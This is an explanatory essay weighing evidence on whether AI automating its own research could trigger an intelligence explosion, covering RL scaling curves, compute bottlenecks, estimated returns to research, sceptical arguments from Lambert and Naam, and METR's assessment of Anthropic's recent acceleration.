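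RL for language models looks much worse. Ord compared two charts OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, giving the model 100 times more compute to answer questions raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 roughly fits this: the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

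Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings it to only 10%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, in July 2025, used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. Starting from Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. If that is right, a data loop can't keep improving for long just by scaling up RL. Ord concluded in November 2025 that most further gains from RL would require models to write ever longer reasoning.

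More recent evidence goes partly against that conclusion. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, outperformed earlier and competing models with fewer tokens. OpenAI didn't say how much RL compute this took, so Ord's estimate may still hold for a fixed training method. But companies keep changing their methods, and Ord's comparison relies mostly on one company's charts for one kind of mathematics test.

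### Curves that flatten

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how RL scores rise with compute. They fitted this curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far and B sets how steep the curve is. M is the compute needed for half of the total gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, M is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours. The next four doublings of compute add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 points.

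Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000 hours.

The ceiling varied by method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer outputs slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

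These ceilings are for a fixed model that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, about 53,000 in the main mathematics runs. They are good evidence that a single round has diminishing returns, but they don't show where a loop would level off if each round brought new problems and a better starting model.

It is also hard to tell from part of a run whether there is a ceiling at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. One curve had a ceiling, and the other added the same number of points for every doubling of compute. Both usually fitted about equally well. When the runs were continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but the run on mathematics and code began to flatten.

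Even without a ceiling on improvement, equal gains require more and more compute. If each doubling of compute adds three points, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute.

Better pretraining can also make RL more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the role of pretraining in chess models that first learned from human play and then practised with RL. More pretraining kept increasing the share of problems the models could solve when given many attempts. A company may therefore gain more by spending part of its budget on a new base model than by extending RL on the old one.

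### When research runs short of experiments

In the research loop, AI systems might produce thousands of ideas for better training methods, but testing them also takes compute. If the number of chips stays fixed, most of the extra ideas may have to wait to be tested. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

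How serious the problem is depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back research.

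The table shows how much research output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double output. But this limit also depends on the starting point. If a laboratory had many chips and few researchers, so that compute had a weight of only 10%, output could rise tenfold before the compute bottleneck made it level off.

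Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether limited compute would prevent runaway growth. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms and F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and λ is below 1 if parallel researchers get in each other's way. AI that can replace human researchers adds to labour, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of that AI.

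Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If σ is above 1, growth runs away when φ + λ exceeds 1, as it does here at 1.2. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, only a third of λ counts, so the sum falls to about 0.73. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so growth runs away only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because growth could then run away even with a constant number of human researchers.

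*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly calculates that, in the middle case, giving compute a weight of about two-thirds cuts the returns to AI labour roughly threefold, to below the level needed for runaway growth.

### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to chip prices.

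The first model treats labour and raw compute as the inputs to research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it so much that its share of spending rose. This suggests they were substituting compute for labour. The estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

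The first model is supported by better data. But if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate much, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The 2.58 estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

A more basic weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant share, such as a half, wouldn't affect the estimates, but both could be wrong if the share changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

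Whitfill and Wu also had to piece together many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they could not separate researchers from other staff. They urge caution because the data are unreliable, cover only four companies and don't show which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Can better experiments replace more experiments?

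Tom Davidson and others who take the possibility of a software explosion seriously reply that a laboratory can learn more from the chips it has. Whitfill and Wu describe how it might do this by putting more labour into choosing experiments, designing them carefully and trying ideas at a small scale first.

Choosing experiments better would produce more improvements from the same chips. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, raising that to one in five doubles the number of improvements. But the success rate can't exceed 100%, so the gain in this example is at most tenfold, unless the AI also finds ideas that bring larger improvements.

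Small experiments could save more compute. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one full-size run. The work by Khatri and colleagues supports this, because they developed their method in runs that used about a sixth as much compute as their largest one. They also found that some methods did better with little compute but worse with more, though fitting a curve of performance against compute could often reveal this early.

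In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, running 1,000 small tests in place of a large one raises the number of experiments only once. If the largest models then grow tenfold and the tests have to grow with them, the number of experiments falls tenfold. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small tests. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck if companies use the savings to train more capable models that need equally large tests.

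Some improvements may also be hard to see at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. A lab that ran only small tests might miss some of the most valuable ideas.

Davidson's side therefore has a good case that AI could speed up research considerably on a fixed number of chips. The case for unlimited acceleration is weaker, because the savings would have to keep growing for as long as the largest experiments keep growing.

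### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take up a small part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. On these figures, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The figures may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about this ratio, which is one of the most important numbers in the dispute.

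Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the research budget goes to running models, so outsiders can't tell what share of that budget goes to generating a data loop's attempts.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. It didn't give the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less, since a 100-fold increase from anything higher would exceed the total. The share could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the second would leave much less compute for experiments.

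OpenAI cautioned that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. The figures also describe AI labour in research, not the generation of training data. But AI researchers, experiments and data generation can all use the same chips. If a laboratory has a fixed supply of chips, using more of them to run AI researchers leaves fewer for testing those researchers' ideas.

### How fast compute can grow

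The supply of compute has grown so far. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. RL compute grew even faster for a time. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3. RL compute can outpace the rest of training only while it is a small part of the total.

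If compute grows 3.3 times a year, it takes just under two years to offset a tenfold fall in the success rate. The 10,000-fold increase that Ord's rule requires to match 100 times more search would take nearly eight years. A company could move faster by taking chips from other uses, but only until those chips run out.

Serving customers takes up some of the same chips. In another July 2026 post, OpenAI described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models was growing faster than capacity. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped by finding some ways to get more output from existing hardware.

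Electricity, money and local opposition could also slow growth. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large after five years. Unless chips became much cheaper, spending would have to rise nearly as much. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

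Better models could help pay for more chips by bringing in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and expect it to be slower than the one in software. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, but outside investors still finance much of their spending. The supply of compute for future rounds therefore depends partly on whether investors keep expecting large returns.

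## What changes when AI also improves the training methods

A data loop that keeps the same training method needs more and more compute as its problems get harder, but a better method could offset that increase. If new algorithms cut the compute needed for generation and training by two-thirds every year, they would help about as much as the current growth in the world's AI computing capacity.

Most forecasts of runaway growth therefore rely on the research loop, in which AI finds better methods itself. According to Transformer, this is the premise of both the *AI 2027* scenario and an earlier series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. An essay in that series, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from algorithms that become about three times as efficient each year. It argues that automation could give a leading laboratory, which has a few hundred researchers, the equivalent of more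 than 100,000 times as many. They could then fit a decade of progress into a year, making algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient. In September 2026, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

A sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up progress once. For progress to keep speeding up, each discovery has to help the next one more than the loss of easy ideas hinders it.

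### When ideas get harder to find

Economists usually describe this contest with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the technology (such as how little compute an algorithm needs), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as A rises, and λ, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, measures how strongly progress responds to research effort.

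With a fixed number of researchers, growth in algorithmic efficiency slows. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves its percentage growth rate. To maintain the old rate, research effort has to grow, and the ratio λ/β determines by how much. Economists call this ratio the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of effort.

The return on research effort is low for the American economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which suggests a return of about 0.27. At that return, doubling productivity takes nearly 13 times as much research effort.

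If a new algorithm halves the compute an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, while the number of human researchers stays the same. Suppose AI does all the research and the return is 0.5. After efficiency doubles, keeping the same pace takes four times the research effort, but only twice as much is available, so progress slows. If the return is 2, keeping pace takes only 1.4 times the effort, and twice as much is still available, so progress speeds up. Progress switches from slowing to speeding up at a return of 1, which is also where the exponent in the general growth equation passes 1.

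Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much the results depend on the return. Suppose the first doubling of AI software after full automation takes a month. With a return of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If the return never fell, there would be infinitely many doublings within 81 days. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware together. The slowdown could therefore be hard to notice during that year.

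### Estimates of the return to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated the return for the American economy and for five kinds of software. The table gives their central estimates.

| Field | Years | Measure of research effort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | Spending divided by researchers' wages | 0.25 |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Test runs per day | 0.8 |
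| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1, which supports the case for an explosion. The fifth, for chess, is below 1 and has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of progress. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true return could easily be 1 or slightly more. The other four are each based on a single average rate of progress and broad assumptions about what values are likely. For computer vision, the field closest to language models, the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4.

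Estimates of the return also depend heavily on the method. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, that is 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

More fundamentally, nobody knows what should count as research effort. Counting authors leaves out the computers they used. If faster computers produced much of the progress in vision, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimate of 1.4 implies. Erdil and colleagues found almost no link between measured research effort and productivity in the American data. They could not statistically rule out that λ is zero, in which case extra effort would do nothing.

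Eth and Davidson adjust these figures in both directions. The estimates mostly cover algorithms that do the same thing with less compute, so they leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, such as better tools and instructions. Eth and Davidson think each of these could raise the return by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers could find easy ideas by looking for algorithms that work only at a scale nobody had tried before, but those ideas would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

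Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, while at 2 it takes about 30% less time. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but say nobody can be confident either way.

They also expect the return to fall to zero eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they argue that this limit may be far away. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, while the largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10²⁶. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, though not that AI researchers would find it quickly.

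### The 15% threshold

At present AI does only part of the research, so the return to research is not enough to tell whether the loop is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, multiply it by two other quantities. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

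Each response is an elasticity. The product of these elasticities is the strength of the loop, which determines whether a gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to produce another gain of the same size.

Cunningham's team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A model's score rises fairly steadily with training compute, by about 4.5 points per doubling. The team assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. In the units of their formula, the score's response to efficiency is 6.5.

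They use 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year.

With these values, the loop reaches a strength of 1 when the remaining response is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then roughly double research effort, enough to double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

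The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of nearly 0.6, well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

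A loop of that strength still speeds up progress. If the three values stayed constant, a gain from an outside source, such as hiring more researchers, would lead to a second gain 0.6 times as large as the first, then a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, these gains would add up to 2.5 times the original, but progress would still depend on outside input.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham's team notes that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the recent gain could be higher. If, for illustration, the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last eight multiplied that by 2.7, the recent gain would be about 13% per point and the loop strength around 0.8.

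### How much the estimate could change

Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Each of the three inputs could be far off.

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list very different estimates of that rate. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year and each index point still added 9% to research productivity.

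| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models only) | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold (value used) | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The last estimate alone would reverse the conclusion. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because OpenAI has greatly increased the compute it uses to run coding models internally. Faster growth in effort would lower the return again. The team also estimates the return by dividing one growth rate by another, which is accurate only if growth has been steady for some time. The same method overstated the return for Stockfish nearly threefold.

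How much research effort rises with capability is the least certain input. Cunningham's team says it has "almost no evidence" for this and considers the fourfold gain very likely too high. Engineers in the survey judged their own productivity, and the results appeared in the report on a different model, Mythos Preview. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor if their experiments still have to wait for chips. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a loop strength of about 0.14 to 0.28 over the same 16 points.

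A second method in the paper also suggests that 9% is too high. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which reflects how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. A company would have to spend 30% to 60% of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 9%, and at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The factor comes from studies of older models, so it may have changed.

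The effect of efficiency on capability is the best measured of the three, but it depends on better algorithms being interchangeable with more compute. They may not be, since algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case described in the paper, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. The models of a company with a fixed number of chips would then stop improving, however good its algorithms became. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they kept getting more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they, or AI systems doing the research, might find algorithms suited to smaller training runs.

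The calculation also leaves out feedback through the rest of the economy, which would make the loop stronger. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, while higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. No company has fully automated software research.

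### Why an acceleration might be temporary

Even if the loop's strength rose above 1, it might not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and give two reasons why this could cause a temporary burst of growth.

AI may not improve every component of training. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the total to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can raise the total past 2. The acceleration stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

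The other reason is that some components are close to their limits. If the code that runs on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can run at most twice as fast. Not every component is so limited, since some algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may keep improving.

The largest early gains should come from improvements that are easy to check. A computer can quickly test whether new code runs a model faster, but finding out whether a new network design is better may take a large training run. Like the data loop, the research loop therefore depends on good verifiers, and it may use up the easily checked improvements first.

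In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are only weak evidence about research at the leading AI companies.

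### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that models are already helping to improve themselves, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. In his March 2026 Interconnects article *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway loop has to keep going without people, produce larger gains each time and lose no efficiency, and he expects all three conditions to fail.

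Lambert first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error or raise a single test score, but leading researchers have to improve many things at once. He says more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, particularly in achieving it without making the model worse at other tasks. He saw a similar hope fail during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, when many people expected automated searches for better network designs to transform the field, but they never changed his job.

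Lambert's argument about large numbers of agents is more persuasive. One researcher can use three or four agents productively, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much parallel work can speed up a task. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even 10,000 agents can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent could.

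Lambert's third source of friction is competition for resources inside companies, where people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars of compute. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, though it reduces the chance that AI systems could run the whole process unsupervised.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the point about agents to criticize the ideas-get-harder model, in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before starting the next. A return to research above 1 is therefore not enough for an explosion. The methods for dividing up and coordinating research must also improve. If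 they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, a return above 1 still produces an explosion. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, growth is faster than before but stays exponential.

Trammell's article also contains the best reply to Lambert. AI systems that do research can start with the same knowledge, share their code and results immediately, and don't need years of training, so replacing human researchers with AI could greatly raise the number who can usefully work together. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another, and each copy could become a better researcher. Trammell thinks that automated research will probably still cause a technological explosion, but that forecasts of its timing omit an important number that researchers have hardly studied.

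Lambert's argument about narrowness has held up less well. He doubted that models would soon make more novel discoveries, but within eight months they had settled famous open problems in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and AI can check the results in both. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with the sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at ordinary jobs.

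Anthropic's tests offer some evidence that models are also getting better at choosing what to do next, the skill Lambert expects to remain scarce. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But unlike a mathematical proof, which is either valid or not, a new training method can raise one score and lower ten others. Lambert's warning about the last few per cent of performance still applies to training methods.

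### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 of the required level. Cunningham's team estimates that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Much of the difference between these estimates could come from uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers, since the gains in METR's survey of technical workers imply a figure of about 4 to 7 times.

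In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), who published Naam's essay, summarises its main arguments. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

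OpenAI's data are the strongest part of the case, because they describe real research at a leading company. As long as people have to step in during tasks lasting a few hours, their time limits how much the AI can do. The usual reply is that this could change quickly. Patel points out that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam himself warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

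The rising cost of AI progress is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the last. But the ideas-get-harder model already includes this pattern. Even with a return to research of 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much effort as the one before. An explosion is still possible if better AI increases the available research effort faster than the required effort grows.

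Naam's most disputed claim is that progress isn't accelerating. Garicano and Imas think it has accelerated, and so does METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. In the passage Smith quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this, because METR used unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability.

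Even if METR is right, the loop could be too weak to sustain itself. If its strength rose from 0.3 to 0.6, it would eventually multiply the effect of outside inputs by about 2.5, up from about 1.4. Progress would speed up by about 75%, entirely because of AI, and would then settle at the new rate unless the loop became stronger still.

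## What has been measured and which measurements would settle the question

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration is based on an unusually close study of the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

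### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

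The part METR could publish is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) estimates the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

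The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, its recent pace of 29 is only 1.45 times as fast.

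One unusually good model can also look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, one model arrives 10 points above the trend, and later models continue at 15 points a year. The index gains 25 points in the year of the jump, about 1.7 times the normal rate, but only 15 the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with Claude Mythos as the jump. Including newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible and raised an earlier estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

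There could have been both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. When dprkay fitted them together, the line after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. In the same comment, dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

### How much of it AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

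Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that research compute matters as well as training compute. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for about 45% of the gain. Any extra labour that came from hiring reduces AI's share further, and Tadepalli puts that share below half.

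METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, so the company's actual figures for research compute would be better evidence than either estimate.

Outsiders can't check those figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially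 sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

That reason is plausible, since a list of which methods worked would help a competitor. But an earlier case shows how much a company's summary can leave out. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, but described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

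Publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

### What the productivity figures measure

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure reflects the number of lines but not their quality.

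The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) thinks the eightfold rise in code is still informative. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Suppose coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time. If every project needed both in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise doesn't fit that assumption unless researchers are writing code they don't need. If the two kinds of work can partly replace each other and matter equally, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

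Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. By contrast, a reader of Kwa's post reported that AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

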